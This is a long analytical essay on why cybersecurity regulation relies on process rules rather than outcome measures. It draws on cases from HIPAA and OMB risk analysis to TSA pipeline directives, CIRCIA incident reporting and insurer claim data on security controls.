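Thaw's clearest case is HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law. Congress told the health secretary to rely on the recommendations of an advisory committee and to consult private organizations before setting security standards. Security chiefs at large companies told Thaw they had taken part in the process. The resulting rule requires each organization to assess its own risks and plan for them, and lets it decide the details of most safeguards.

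"Capture" may be too strong a word for this, since the advisory committee's 18 members include academics, government officials and experts on consumer interests. The evidence of capture is weaker still for the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the 1999 law behind the bank guidelines and the FTC's Safeguards Rule. The Act required the agencies to consult each other and, where appropriate, state insurance authorities, but did not mention consulting private firms. Thaw reports that the agencies work closely with industry in practice, and infers that they did so here because information security was not their specialty.

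Thaw defends the arrangement by arguing that firms know more than regulators about threats and which defenses work. If he is right, the explanations based on missing information and institutional interests partly overlap. Regulators who don't know enough to write a rule ask the firms, and the firms propose rules they find acceptable. But on this account, regulators mostly lacked technical knowledge, and they could not have learned how to secure a hospital's network from a complete count of breaches.

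### Annual loss expectancy

The longest test comes from the federal government, whose policy for almost two decades was to base the security of its own computers on estimates of expected loss. In July 1978 OMB ordered agencies to analyze the risks to their systems. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) described a method that the Bureau had adapted from Robert Courtney's work at IBM.

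Courtney's method calculates a system's *annual loss expectancy*. A team lists the threats to the system and estimates, for each one, the loss *I* from a single event and the number of events per year, *F*. The annual loss expectancy is the sum of *F* × *I* over all threats. A safeguard is worth buying if it lowers that sum by more than its annual cost.

The idea was already several years old. According to Boise State University's textbook chapter *Terminology & Concepts*, a working group at a 1972 workshop drew on Courtney's work to propose estimating the likelihood and cost of six risks: the accidental or deliberate destruction, disclosure or modification of data. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974) included a section on annual loss expectancy.

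To make the estimates easier, the Bureau let teams round everything to a power of ten. Losses ran from $10 to $100 million, and frequencies from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. If *i* is the power of ten for the loss and *f* is the position of the frequency on an eight-step scale, the formula becomes

annual loss expectancy = 10^(*f* + *i* − 3) ÷ 3

A loss of $100,000 has *i* = 5, and "once in three years" is the third step, so the result is 10⁵ ÷ 3, or about $33,000 a year. Here is an invented system with three threats:

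| Threat | Loss per event | Frequency | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | $1,000 | Once in 10 days | $33,000 |
| Diverted payments | $100,000 | Once in 3 years | $33,000 |
| Major fire | $10 million | Once in 300 years | $33,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$100,000** |

The three threats count equally toward the total, but their rates are not equally easy to check. The agency could confirm the rate of clerical errors from a few months of records. By the rule of three, it would need about 900 years without a fire to show from its own experience that the risk was below one in 300 a year. Insurers had records of fires in other buildings, but nobody had comparable records of employees diverting payments.

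The Bureau expected teams to worry about events with no history and assured them that common sense would help. Its example was a payment system in which a dishonest employee could easily change a recipient's address and collect the checks. The team could expect this fraud more often than once in 30 years and probably much less often than once in ten days, so it had to choose between once in three years and once in 100 days. The Bureau advised choosing once in three years if one or two hundred people knew about the weakness, and once in 100 days if nearly a thousand knew or if managers tolerated a certain amount of dishonesty.

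That choice changes the expected loss tenfold. At $100,000 per fraud, the loss is $33,000 a year on the lower estimate and $333,000 on the higher one. A control that cost $100,000 a year would be a waste of money on the lower estimate but a bargain on the higher one. The Bureau thought that estimates within a factor of ten were accurate enough for most purposes. It thought teams could refine the important ones when they chose safeguards, but that would have required the data they lacked.

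Institutional interests could also influence the figures. Reed's *Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* describes an earlier version of the Bureau's method, in which management appoints a team from within the organization to make the estimates. Managers who didn't want to spend money on security could choose people likely to agree with them.

The 1978 policy was a process rule, even though it produced numbers. Agencies had to carry out a risk analysis, but the method set no maximum for the result. Annual loss expectancy was also an estimate of future harm, not a measure of outcomes. Still, the Bureau held that audits, checklists and attempted break-ins could not replace risk analysis because they did not consider how likely an event was or how much damage it would do.

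*Measuring Risk* (Slayton, 2015), a history of the debate in the 1970s and 1980s, found that regulators valued risk analysis because they associated it with objectivity, control and efficiency. Practitioners disputed the final number it produced. Slayton thinks risk analysis was most useful as a way for organizations to learn about their own systems, but many were tempted to treat it as a formality. The Boise State chapter adds that two researchers at RAND, a research institute, developed formulas for computer risk that were not very useful because there was so little data to put into them.

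In Slayton's history, the regulators wanted a measurement that the people doing the measuring didn't believe in. That fits poorly with the idea that regulators will settle for whatever is easiest to check.

By the mid-1980s, many federal agencies were analyzing security risks without making much use of the results. *Automated Information Systems Security in Federal Civil Agencies* (Franklin, 1985) reported to Congress on a GAO survey of 25 critical systems at 17 agencies. Nineteen systems had had a risk analysis within the past five years, and 14 had used one to decide their current level of security. GAO judged that agencies had applied risk management as a whole to only eight systems. Officials at several agencies blamed weak commitment from managers, too little money and too little help in carrying out the policy, and Franklin did not list missing data among the reasons.

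### Why OMB gave up on measurement

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) dropped its requirement for a formal risk analysis in February 1996, when it revised the security appendix to Circular A-130, its main policy on federal information. The summary of *Management of Federal Information Resources* (1996) says the revision "emphasizes the management of risk rather than its measurement". According to Part B of the appendix, agencies had spent heavily on complex analyses of particular risks, but these analyses had done little to make their systems more secure. OMB thought agencies would do better to assess risks in general terms and then act.

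The draft of the Office of Management and Budget's *Security of Federal Automated Information* (1995) gave the same reasons. It followed meetings with 28 departments and agencies about their security programs. Of the 32 comments OMB received on the draft, several called formal risk analyses not worthwhile and welcomed their removal. Several others favored keeping them, partly because senior managers would be hard to convince of the need for security without one. According to a summary of GAO's *Revisions to OMB's Circular A-130*, GAO also asked for a specific requirement to assess risk. OMB replied that formal analyses were often too complex and detailed for every system, but that agencies still had to consider threats, vulnerabilities and the value of what they were protecting.

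OMB's stated reasons were therefore complexity, cost and lack of benefit, but missing data could have caused all three. OMB referred agencies to *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a 1995 handbook from NIST, the successor to the National Bureau of Standards. NIST warned that historical information about many threats was weak, especially human ones. Good input for an analysis could cost too much or be impossible to get, and NIST singled out data on how common a threat was and how well a proposed safeguard would work. Anyone using annual loss expectancy to choose a safeguard needs those two numbers. A team without records has to estimate them in meetings, which makes the analysis expensive, and the result is still a guess, which limits the benefit.

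Some of the effort would have remained even with perfect records, because teams had to go through every application and ask what could go wrong at each step. The Bureau called this work tedious and suggested that teams meet for only half of each day.

Missing data also does not easily explain why OMB dropped the requirement for risk analyses in 1996, because the data had been missing in 1978 as well. The best defense of that explanation is that the threats had changed. GAO's *Managers Need To Provide Better Protection For Federal Automatic Data Processing Facilities*, from the period when OMB first ordered risk analyses, covered losses from bombings, fires, floods, frauds, thefts, embezzlements and human errors. By 1996 agencies had connected their computers to outside networks and also had to worry about hackers, whose break-ins mostly went unnoticed. NIST considered the data on fires and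 floods to be stronger. The average risk analysis in 1996 therefore probably rested on worse evidence than earlier ones had. But OMB never made this argument, and it did not keep the requirement for fires and floods, where the data were better.

The main evidence against the missing-data explanation is that the government had a way to measure security. Defense Department test attacks had yielded a success rate since 1992, and OMB could have asked other agencies to run similar tests and lower that rate. OMB listed such tests among the tools that could help with a security review, but considered these tools "no substitute for a formal management review" at least every three years.

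OMB required every major system to have a person responsible for security, a security plan, periodic reviews and a manager's written authorization to operate. An auditor can check for all four without testing the system itself. An agency that lacked a responsible person, a plan or an authorization had to consider declaring a formal deficiency.

According to GAO, the Computer Security Act of 1987 had required agencies to write a security plan for every sensitive system and submit it to NIST and the National Security Agency for comment. OMB's 1996 revision cut back this kind of central reporting, which OMB would have had little reason to do if it mainly wanted documents that were easy to check.

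The A-130 case partly supports the missing-data explanation. Poor data probably helped to discredit annual loss expectancy, but it doesn't explain why OMB preferred a management review to a measured success rate.

### Patch deadlines for pipelines

In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its 5,500-mile network for most of a week. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security, responded with its first mandatory cyber rules for the industry. Its July 2021 directive gave operators 15 days to install patches for critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 30 days to install all others. Operators also had to reset every password on their office systems by August 25 and on their industrial equipment by November 23. The TSA would mostly have needed to compare dates to check compliance.

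Operators protested that the deadlines ignored how their systems worked and were impossible to meet. The TSA replaced the directive in July 2022. The new version covers only critical systems, and each operator decides how urgent a patch is and sets its own timetable, giving priority to flaws on a federal list of those that attackers are exploiting. Operators also set their own schedule for changing passwords, and must document other protections for any critical system that won't follow the schedule. They must send the TSA a plan for assessing their own security, but Dempsey points out that they don't have to send the results unless the TSA asks.

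The TSA replaced something it could measure with something it mostly could not, though how to classify the two directives is disputed. The government and the industry both praised the new directive as performance-based, but Dempsey considers it mainly management-based and the original prescriptive. Healey considers the original directive one of the most performance-based cyber rules ever written, and finds it ironic that the TSA withdrew it after calls for more performance-based regulation.

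The operators' objections explain this change much better than missing data does, since the date of a patch is easy to record. Although the operators asked for performance-based regulation, they welcomed a rule with no measure of performance.

The operators may still have been right about the deadlines. Attackers exploit only a small fraction of known flaws, and some patches disrupt industrial equipment. Healey warns that a security team trying to meet a strict deadline may have no time for more serious risks. To answer these objections, the TSA would have needed to know how many more breaches a 15-day deadline prevents than, say, a 60-day one. Little such evidence existed in 2022, and the review of field studies that ranks prompt patching as the second most effective measure did not come out until two years later.

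Missing outcome data probably did contribute, though indirectly. The TSA had already written a process rule, and without evidence that its deadlines prevented breaches, it could not easily defend the strict version. It didn't give way on everything, though. Dempsey thinks the new directive arguably strengthened the logging section, which now requires operators to continuously collect and analyze data on possible intrusions.

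### Two hours to recover

Clearing and settlement firms complete trades and payments between other financial firms, so disruption from an outage at one can spread quickly. In 2003 US regulators called on the most important of these firms to resume work within two hours of a disruption. A firm can time its recovery in a rehearsal, so measuring it doesn't depend on attacks or breach reports. This fits the missing-data explanation, which predicts that regulators will set numerical targets for security results they can measure.

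Regulators set recovery times for financial firms in 2003 but did not do so in a similar letter in 2020. They instead asked the firms' boards to decide how much disruption they could tolerate and to keep operations within that limit. Recovery time was no harder to measure in 2020 than in 2003, so missing data cannot explain the change, though a preference for flexibility can.

Coglianese and Lazer's framework suggests a more public-spirited reason. A single number would have been less suitable if the 2020 letter was meant for a more varied group of firms. Healey also doesn't say that the regulators withdrew the two-hour target, so they may have added the tolerances to it. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a retreat than the pipeline directives are.

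It also shows that the supposed beneficiaries of process rules do not all want the same thing. A chief information security officer told Healey that companies may not want specific cyber rules, but that people in his job do. If a rule calls for "timely" recovery and a firm recovers in eight hours, its security chief may consider that exceptionally fast and still face a regulator who disagrees. With a two-hour limit, everyone knows in advance what counts as failure. Security chiefs who want protection from blame have a reason to support specific rules, including measurable ones, while their employers prefer flexibility, which they got in the pipeline case.

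Bank examiners started reviewing banks' data processing around 1970, three decades before the security guidelines. They were probably extending a method they already used, since bank examinations had long covered management and internal controls as well as the accounts. It is very unlikely that they chose this method because breach counts had proved inadequate, since few people had tried to count computer breaches by then.

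Bank regulators have good data on loan losses because banks record them carefully and report them to the government. Regulators use such figures to set numerical requirements for capital, which absorbs losses, but examiners still check how a bank approves its loans. If security had followed the same pattern, better breach data would have added some numbers to the guidelines, but the guidelines would still have required a written security program.

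### Cause or permission

Missing data caused process rules if regulators with good data would have written outcome rules. If regulators would have written process rules anyway, and the lack of data made it hard to show that those rules were failing, then missing data only permitted them.

Most of the evidence suggests that missing data permitted process rules rather than caused them. The OMB case comes closest to causation, because good records would have made annual loss estimates cheaper and more believable, and OMB might have kept them. But agencies would still have been following a process rule, since nobody was proposing to penalize an agency for a high estimate. If the TSA had known how many breaches its patching deadlines prevented, it would have either had a stronger argument for them or learned that the operators were right. The argument would probably still have been about deadlines,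 not a maximum number of breaches.

These cases show that a measurable requirement can lose out to industry objections or official habit. But none of these regulators ever had a reliable breach rate, so the cases cannot show that a good breach count would also have lost out.

State breach notification laws come closer to testing that. By May 2013, 46 states required organizations that lost control of people's personal information to tell those people. Thaw points out that these laws are triggered by an outcome, the breach itself. State legislatures wrote them without leaving the details to an agency or, by his account, to industry. Legislatures also didn't need to know how many breaches were normal, because the laws set no limit and instead made each known breach expensive and embarrassing.

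However, the laws exempted data that the organization had encrypted, and firms responded mainly to the exemption. The security chief of a large healthcare organization told Thaw that investment had moved "essentially to crypto" (encryption). Several of the security chiefs he interviewed said their organizations had adopted encryption because of the laws and the publicity around other firms' breaches. They had no particular evidence that it would reduce identity theft. Legislatures had found a way to penalize an outcome despite the missing data, but firms still concentrated on one safeguard that an auditor could check.

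## The view that governments left the data uncollected

On this view, regulators lacked outcome data because governments seldom asked for it, so the shortage is weak evidence that security can't be measured. A legislature that can require a firm to notify every customer after a breach can also require it to report the estimated damage to a statistics office, but US legislatures mostly required only the notices.

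*Counting the Costs* (Scott, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest recent case for this view. Scott points out that officials do not know how much harm cyber incidents cause each year or whether it is rising. They also do not know how well their policies work, so they cannot rank safeguards by the harm each one prevents. The Federal Reserve would be in a similar position if it had to set interest rates without figures for inflation or unemployment.

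### What officials count instead

Scott complains that official metrics track activity rather than outcomes. When GAO criticized the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy for lacking outcome measures, the White House office in charge replied that such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". Progress under the strategy's implementation plan was measured by whether each proposal had been enacted and had a budget. GAO suggested counting incident reports and government operations against hackers. Scott rejects both measures because incident reports could rise if there were more attacks or if victims reported more of them, and a rise in operations could mean only that the FBI was more active.

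He wants the government to measure harm directly, in four categories: financial loss, physical harm, downtime and compromised information. He treats everything else, including how many firms use a safeguard and even how many incidents occur, as a description of the system that produces the harm. This is a stricter standard than a breach count, which counts a stolen mailing list and a closed hospital as one breach each.

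Password rules show why he distrusts measures of adoption. NIST used to recommend complicated passwords and frequent changes. Users rotated between similar passwords and added endings such as "123!", which attackers learned to guess. A survey of adoption would have shown steady progress while the advice was making accounts less secure. NIST eventually dropped the advice, so evidence can sometimes lead standards bodies to remove a safeguard from a list, despite Herley's argument.

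Existing estimates of harm are nearly useless for policy. For 2022, the International Monetary Fund put reported losses worldwide at around $5 billion, the FBI's complaint center put losses in the United States alone at $10.3 billion, and a White House official cited a worldwide figure of $8.4 trillion. The estimates cover different things, and few come with a full account of their methods. One team of researchers warned readers not to add up the figures in its table of cybercrime costs, but journalists did, and the global total they reported consisted largely of British income tax evasion scaled up twentyfold.

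Official US crime statistics provide little data on cybercrime. Until 2021 the FBI's main system for compiling police reports had no code for cybercrime among its core offenses, according to the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025). The system that replaced it has a field for whether the offender used computer equipment, but the latest manual narrows this to handheld devices, apparently to record people who text while driving. Canada's police statistics have had a cybercrime field since 2004, and reporting there is mandatory. This contrast supports the idea that the US data are missing partly by choice, though Canada's figures cover only what victims tell the police.

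### Proposals for a statistics office

In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group Congress created to devise a national cyber strategy, proposed a Bureau of Cyber Statistics. A 2021 Senate bill based on the idea would have required cyber insurers and companies that clean up after breaches to send the bureau data every 180 days. These companies already see many incidents that their clients never announce, so the bureau would not have had to persuade each victim to report. Congress did not pass the bill.

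Scott would instead enlarge the existing Office of Homeland Security Statistics and have it combine reports from all federal and state reporting systems. He would also require firms to update their initial reports with a revised estimate of the damage and explain how they reached it.

The National Academies panel was less optimistic. Congress had asked for the study in the Better Cybercrime Metrics Act of 2022, which also required the FBI to add a cybercrime category to its police statistics. The panel concluded that adding one category would not be enough to measure cybercrime and that no single source could yield an exact count. At least 13 federal agencies collect information on cybercrime, but they have no common definitions and nobody is responsible for combining their results. The panel called for a clearinghouse to combine them, but the National Academies declined to say which agency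 should run it.

Some of the panel's difficulties would remain however much money Congress spent. If a breach at one company exposes a million people's records, a statistician has to decide whether to count one victim or a million. The panel also distinguished cybercrime from security incidents, which can result from honest mistakes. So its findings partly support the view that security is inherently hard to measure. But the government could appoint an office to combine the data from 13 agencies without first solving every classification problem.

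### What reporting duties have delivered

Governments have imposed many reporting duties without an office to make sense of the results. A 2023 federal list had 52 US requirements, in effect or proposed. These are some of the most important duties in the US and abroad:

| Duty | What must be reported | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Exposure of personal data | People affected, and often a state official | Varies | 2003 (California) |
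| SEC disclosure rule | Incidents that matter to investors | The public | 4 business days after the firm decides the incident is material | 2023 |
| CIRCIA (US critical infrastructure) | Substantial incidents and ransom payments | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for payments | Final rule pending in November 2026 |
| Australian ransom rule | Ransom payments | Australian Signals Directorate | 72 hours | May 2025 |
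| EU's NIS2 directive | Significant incidents | National authorities | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | October 2024 (deadline for national laws) |
| UK NIS Regulations | Incidents with a significant impact on an essential service | The sector's regulator | 72 hours | 2018 |

State breach laws have produced the most reports and the best evidence of an effect. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit, counted more than 3,100 data compromises in 2024, many of them from notices these laws require. Because states adopted the laws at different times, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti were able to compare how identity theft changed in states with and without one. In a 2011 paper using complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

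Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, since most victims do not know how the thief got their information. The laws may also have prompted more complaints, because people who receive a breach notice tend to check their accounts. If so, the true effect would be larger than the estimate. Still, the researchers used a database the FTC already kept to estimate how a security law affected the harm it was meant to prevent.

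These laws also provide the clearest case of a breach report changing the rules. In 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, revealed that criminals had obtained records on about 145,000 people. At first it notified only Californians, because only California required it to. The outcry helped persuade many other states to pass similar laws, though legislators were responding to one scandal rather than to a trend in breach numbers.

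The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires listed companies to disclose any cyber incident that a reasonable investor would consider important. By early 2025, public companies had filed nearly 200 incident reports, including some that the rule did not require, but Scott found that only seven included a cost estimate. Some costs appear elsewhere. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights around the world in July 2024, Delta Air Lines reported a loss of at least $500 million in a part of the form that is not specific to cyber incidents. One insurance firm had estimated airlines' losses at $860 million, so either Delta lost far more than its rivals or the estimate was too low.

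The SEC did respond to the reports it received. Companies were using the new section of the form for incidents they had not found to be material, so in May 2024 an SEC official asked them to report those in a different section. This made the filings easier to interpret but did not change what companies had to do about security.

*Are Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Working?*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, examines how reporting duties changed companies. Its author, Nate Low, interviewed over a dozen security chiefs, lawyers, officials and other experts around mid-2024. They agreed that boards were paying more attention to security, and three lawyers said more companies were holding hours-long breach rehearsals at their annual board meetings. Low found no evidence yet that companies were spending more on security itself, or that agencies were using the reports to warn other firms.

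One security chief had used the SEC rule to win a bigger budget. Another said that auditors, lawyers and executives were inundating the security team with questions, even though the company had not had a significant incident that year. The sample was small, and the rule was less than a year old. But the interviews suggest that a duty to report outcomes can produce a lot of process, much as the breach notification laws led firms to focus on encryption.

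### The long wait for CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would come closest to filling the gap. Congress passed it in March 2022, ten months after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. It covers 16 sectors. A security executive quoted in *US* (Poireault, 2026), a feature on the coming rules, puts the number of covered organizations at about 316,000.

More than four years later, the law has not produced any mandatory reports. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still pending on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to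 CISA.

Industry objections explain much of the delay. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) recounts that companies told CISA the proposal covered too many firms, duplicated other rules, demanded sensitive information and would flood the agency with trivial reports. CISA took more time to respond and held town halls in June 2026, which Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, treat as a guide to what the final rule may contain. Congress did choose to collect the data, but the firms that would have to supply it helped slow the process, so the view that governments chose not to collect data overlaps here with the view that process rules suit the regulated firms.

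Even a prompt rule might not have given Scott the data he wants. Few victims know within 72 hours what an incident has cost them, so the useful figures would have to come from later updates. In November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed form for incident reports. The new questions Mascellino describes cover the type of attack and the attackers' behavior, and the answers help CISA warn other targets but do not measure harm.

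The government also gave up the Cyber Safety Review Board, established in 2022, on which officials and private experts investigated major breaches in depth. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, describes it as loosely modeled on the board that investigates US plane crashes. In a 2024 report, the cyber board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. Microsoft then said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to security. One detailed investigation may therefore have changed a large company's behavior more than the SEC's first 200 or so filings did.

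In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members. In its memo, the department cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The board was then investigating Chinese intrusions at US telecommunications firms. In May 2025 senators asked the department to re-establish the board, in a letter released by Senator Warner's office (2025). A department official said that would happen "at the right time", SC Media reported. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in November 2026 members of both parties were proposing a new board that would also cover AI.

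### Reporting in Australia, Britain and the EU

Australia has required organizations to report serious breaches of personal data to its privacy regulator since 2018, and the regulator received 1,113 reports in 2024. Two breaches in late 2022, at the telecoms company Optus and the health insurer Medibank, each exposed data on nearly 10 million people. Within months, Parliament raised the maximum penalty for serious privacy violations from about A$2 million to at least A$50 million. As with ChoicePoint, lawmakers were responding to famous cases and did not need the annual count. The ransom rule that began in 2025 applies to businesses with turnover above A$3 million and limits how the government can use their reports against them.

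Ali and Hicks found 30 cyber incident reports for 2024 under Britain's rules for essential services. Those rules require a report only when an incident has a significant impact, so a water company need not report an intruder who has entered its network but done nothing yet. This weakness led to a bill, introduced in November 2025, that would extend the duty to incidents capable of having such an impact and require a first notice within 24 hours.

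EU countries reported 309 significant cyber incidents in health care for 2023, more than in any other critical sector. The European Commission cited that figure in January 2025 when it published a plan to help hospitals with their security. This is a rare case of officials using a count to decide where to focus. But the plan offered hospitals guidance and support and did not set a limit on incidents. The high count may also partly reflect more thorough reporting.

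### Why firms keep quiet

A firm that reports a breach gives customers and regulators a reason to sue it. In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security. Russian hackers had used the company's product to reach thousands of other organizations. The court allowed a claim that SolarWinds had misled investors with a security statement on its website. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, but by then law firms had been training security teams to write about weaknesses in ways that limited liability.

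Concern for the share price gives managers another reason not to disclose attacks. The accounting researchers Amir, Levi and Livne compared attacks that US companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld and others later exposed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent after the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6 percent in the month the withheld ones came to light. The withheld attacks may have been worse, and so would have hurt share prices more even if companies had disclosed them. A manager who expects an attack to stay secret can also expect to avoid the smaller loss by withholding it.

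Legal privilege also affects what firms write down. After a breach, a company usually hires investigators to find out what went wrong, and people suing the company want the investigators' report. The company's lawyers often do the hiring, because US courts protect some material prepared for a lawsuit. The protection is unreliable, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give its investigators' report to customers who were suing over a 2019 breach. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, who interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers, found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a report at all, so sometimes there is no written explanation for a statistics office to collect.

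Even those who compile statistics can have reasons to avoid a full count. The National Academies panel reports that local police worry about new categories of crime because these make their crime rates jump and leave them with more unsolved cases. The panel suggests a separate code for cybercrimes that local police could not be expected to solve.

CIRCIA tries to counter these incentives by exempting firms' reports from public records requests and barring the government from using them as evidence in enforcement actions. The executive quoted by Poireault warns that this protection does not cover the underlying incident or information the firm hands over under subpoena. The protection is therefore fairly modest, ensuring only that reporting does not worsen a firm's legal position. A firm that fails to report risks a subpoena and referral to the Justice Department, and a federal contractor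 could lose its right to bid.

Legal protections also have to last. A separate 2015 law protecting companies that share information about threats expired in September 2025. Brown notes in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What* that Congress renewed it retroactively for only one year. A company lawyer would find it hard to recommend a long-term sharing program on those terms.

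State breach laws and the SEC rule work by exposing firms to customers and investors, who can punish careless ones. A confidential report to CISA doesn't create that pressure. Governments can keep both kinds of duty, using public notices to create pressure and confidential reports to gather statistics. Scott's statistics office would publish anonymized totals from the confidential reports.

Common definitions would help because a firm subject to several rules may have to decide under each one whether the same event counts as an incident. The security chiefs Low interviewed said nobody wanted to define a material incident, since any definition could later be used against them, so companies were overreporting. CIRCIA set up a federal council to reconcile the overlapping rules. In September 2026, the national cyber director said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final CIRCIA rule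 to existing ones (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

A reporting law can at best reveal what firms know, so it doesn't help with breaches that the victim never notices. Thieves usually copy data rather than remove it, so nothing appears to be missing. The hackers who broke in through SolarWinds' software had access to some networks for about nine months before anyone discovered them.

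### Would complete reporting be enough?

One objection to this view is that rare events would remain rare even if every firm reported everything it knew. The objection is decisive for a single bank, because no reporting law can make ten years without a serious incident prove that its security is good, but it is much weaker for a whole economy.

In the earlier example, confirming that a safeguard cuts the annual risk of a serious breach from 2 percent to 1 percent took about 2,300 firm-years per group. If half of the 316,000 organizations under CIRCIA had the safeguard, each group would have 158,000 members and accumulate 2,300 firm-years in less than a week. If the safeguard instead cut the risk from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, each group would need about 470,000 firm-years, or three years of reports. Both calculations assume that the two groups are otherwise alike and equally good at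 noticing breaches. CIRCIA could therefore produce useful evidence on breaches far too rare for any one firm to learn from.

Better reporting will not settle how bad the next catastrophe affecting thousands of firms at once might be, because one disputed entry can substantially change the average loss. Scott discusses a list of 25 cyber incidents that each cost at least $800 million, with an average of $14.8 billion and a maximum of $66 billion. The list leaves out the SolarWinds attack, which one estimate puts at $100 billion for the cleanup alone. Including it at that figure would raise the average by more than a fifth, to about $18 billion. Scott accepts that better reporting has this limit, and suggests also looking at near misses and at how many firms depend on the same system.

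For ordinary breaches, a bigger problem is that reports come only from victims. CIRCIA asks victims to describe the defenses they had in place. Suppose it turns out that 40 percent of them had a particular safeguard. If 40 percent of all firms have it, victims are no different from anyone else, and there is no sign that it helps. If 70 percent of all firms have it, the safeguard looks very effective. When breaches are rare, the risk for firms with the safeguard relative to firms without it is approximately

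[*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)] ÷ [*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)]

where *v* is the share of victims that have the safeguard and *s* is the share of all firms that do. With *v* at 0.4 and *s* at 0.7, the result is about 0.29, so firms with the safeguard would have less than a third of the risk. The government could estimate *s* by surveying a random sample of a few thousand firms, which would be far cheaper than collecting reports from all 316,000.

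The Defense Department already collects data it could use for such a comparison. About 72,000 contractors and subcontractors must report cyber incidents to it, and many must also submit a score for how well they meet the 110 controls in the federal standard. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that similar rules for other federal contractors are nearly complete and will require both NIST controls and 72-hour breach reporting. The Defense Department could match its contractors' scores to their incident reports without a new law. It would first need to audit a sample of the scores, because they may be unreliable. Most of the ten contractors that the inspector general checked in 2019 had not enforced a basic control.

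## Whether audited controls reduce breaches

Insurers already compare firms' safeguards with their losses. An insurer can ask applicants which safeguards they have, or scan their networks from outside, and later see which of them file claims. Firms must report a loss to get a payout, which avoids part of the reporting problem. If firms with the safeguards that auditors check file fewer claims, a regulator can reasonably audit those safeguards instead of counting breaches; otherwise, the audits are mostly paperwork.

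*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, the review that ranks reducing the attack surface first and prompt patching second, brings together much of this evidence. Woods and Seymour, who wrote it, both have ties to Coalition, a cyber insurer that produced one of the studies in the review. The article declares no conflict of interest.

### Which controls go with fewer claims

Woods and Seymour took academic studies from earlier literature reviews, searched for white papers from insurers and brokers, and asked a few practitioners about work by security companies. A study qualified if it used data from real systems facing real attackers, tested a security control, procedure or technology, and related it to an outcome that mattered to the whole organization. The last condition ruled out, for example, tests of whether antivirus software recognizes a particular virus. They also dropped studies from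 before 2017 because ransomware had changed the threat so much. Of the 18 studies that remained, 11 came from industry and 7 from academia.

The 18 studies yielded 128 variables, each with a coefficient for its link to the outcome. Woods and Seymour could not average the coefficients because the studies had different designs and defined the same control in different ways. Instead, they grouped similar variables and looked for those that repeatedly ranked near the top across studies. Their ranking therefore shows which controls had the most consistent results, but not how many breaches each one prevents.

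The clearest figures come from Marsh, an insurance broker that matched firms' questionnaire answers on eleven controls to their claims. For each control, Marsh divided the probability of a claim among firms that answered no by the probability among firms that answered yes. These are the six ratios that Woods and Seymour report, with the reduction in claims that each implies:

| Control | Claim probability, "no" ÷ "yes" | Fewer claims among "yes" firms |
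|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 82% |
| Privileged access management | 2.92 | 66% |
| Endpoint monitoring | 2.23 | 55% |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 31% |

Hardening means switching off or locking down whatever a system does not need, such as unused services. Privileged access management limits and tracks the use of administrator accounts, and endpoint monitoring watches laptops and servers for signs of an intruder.

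Other studies support ranking attack surface first. Among Fortune 500 companies, the number of open ports (network entry points where a computer accepts connections) predicted several signs of compromise over time. Patching speed was the best technical predictor of claims in one insurance study and the second best variable in two others. Coalition found that customers with one unresolved critical flaw were 33 percent more likely to file a claim. That effect is small compared with Marsh's figure for hardening, so patching ranks second more because its effect is consistent across studies than because it is large. Customers running software that its maker no longer supported had 3.69 times the odds of a claim.

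Marsh tested each control separately, so a control's measured effect includes the effect of everything else its users do well. Woods and Seymour cite a ransomware study in which firms with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69 percent of cases, compared with 81 percent for firms without it. A second proof of identity at login does nothing to restore locked files, so the firms that used it were probably better prepared in other ways. Confounding can also hide a control's benefit. Financial firms invest in the best controls but still suffer many attacks because criminals target them more.

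Epidemiologists have a formula for how strong a hidden difference between two groups must be to explain a ratio *R* away completely. If the difference is linked equally strongly to the control and to the claims, each link must be at least

*R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

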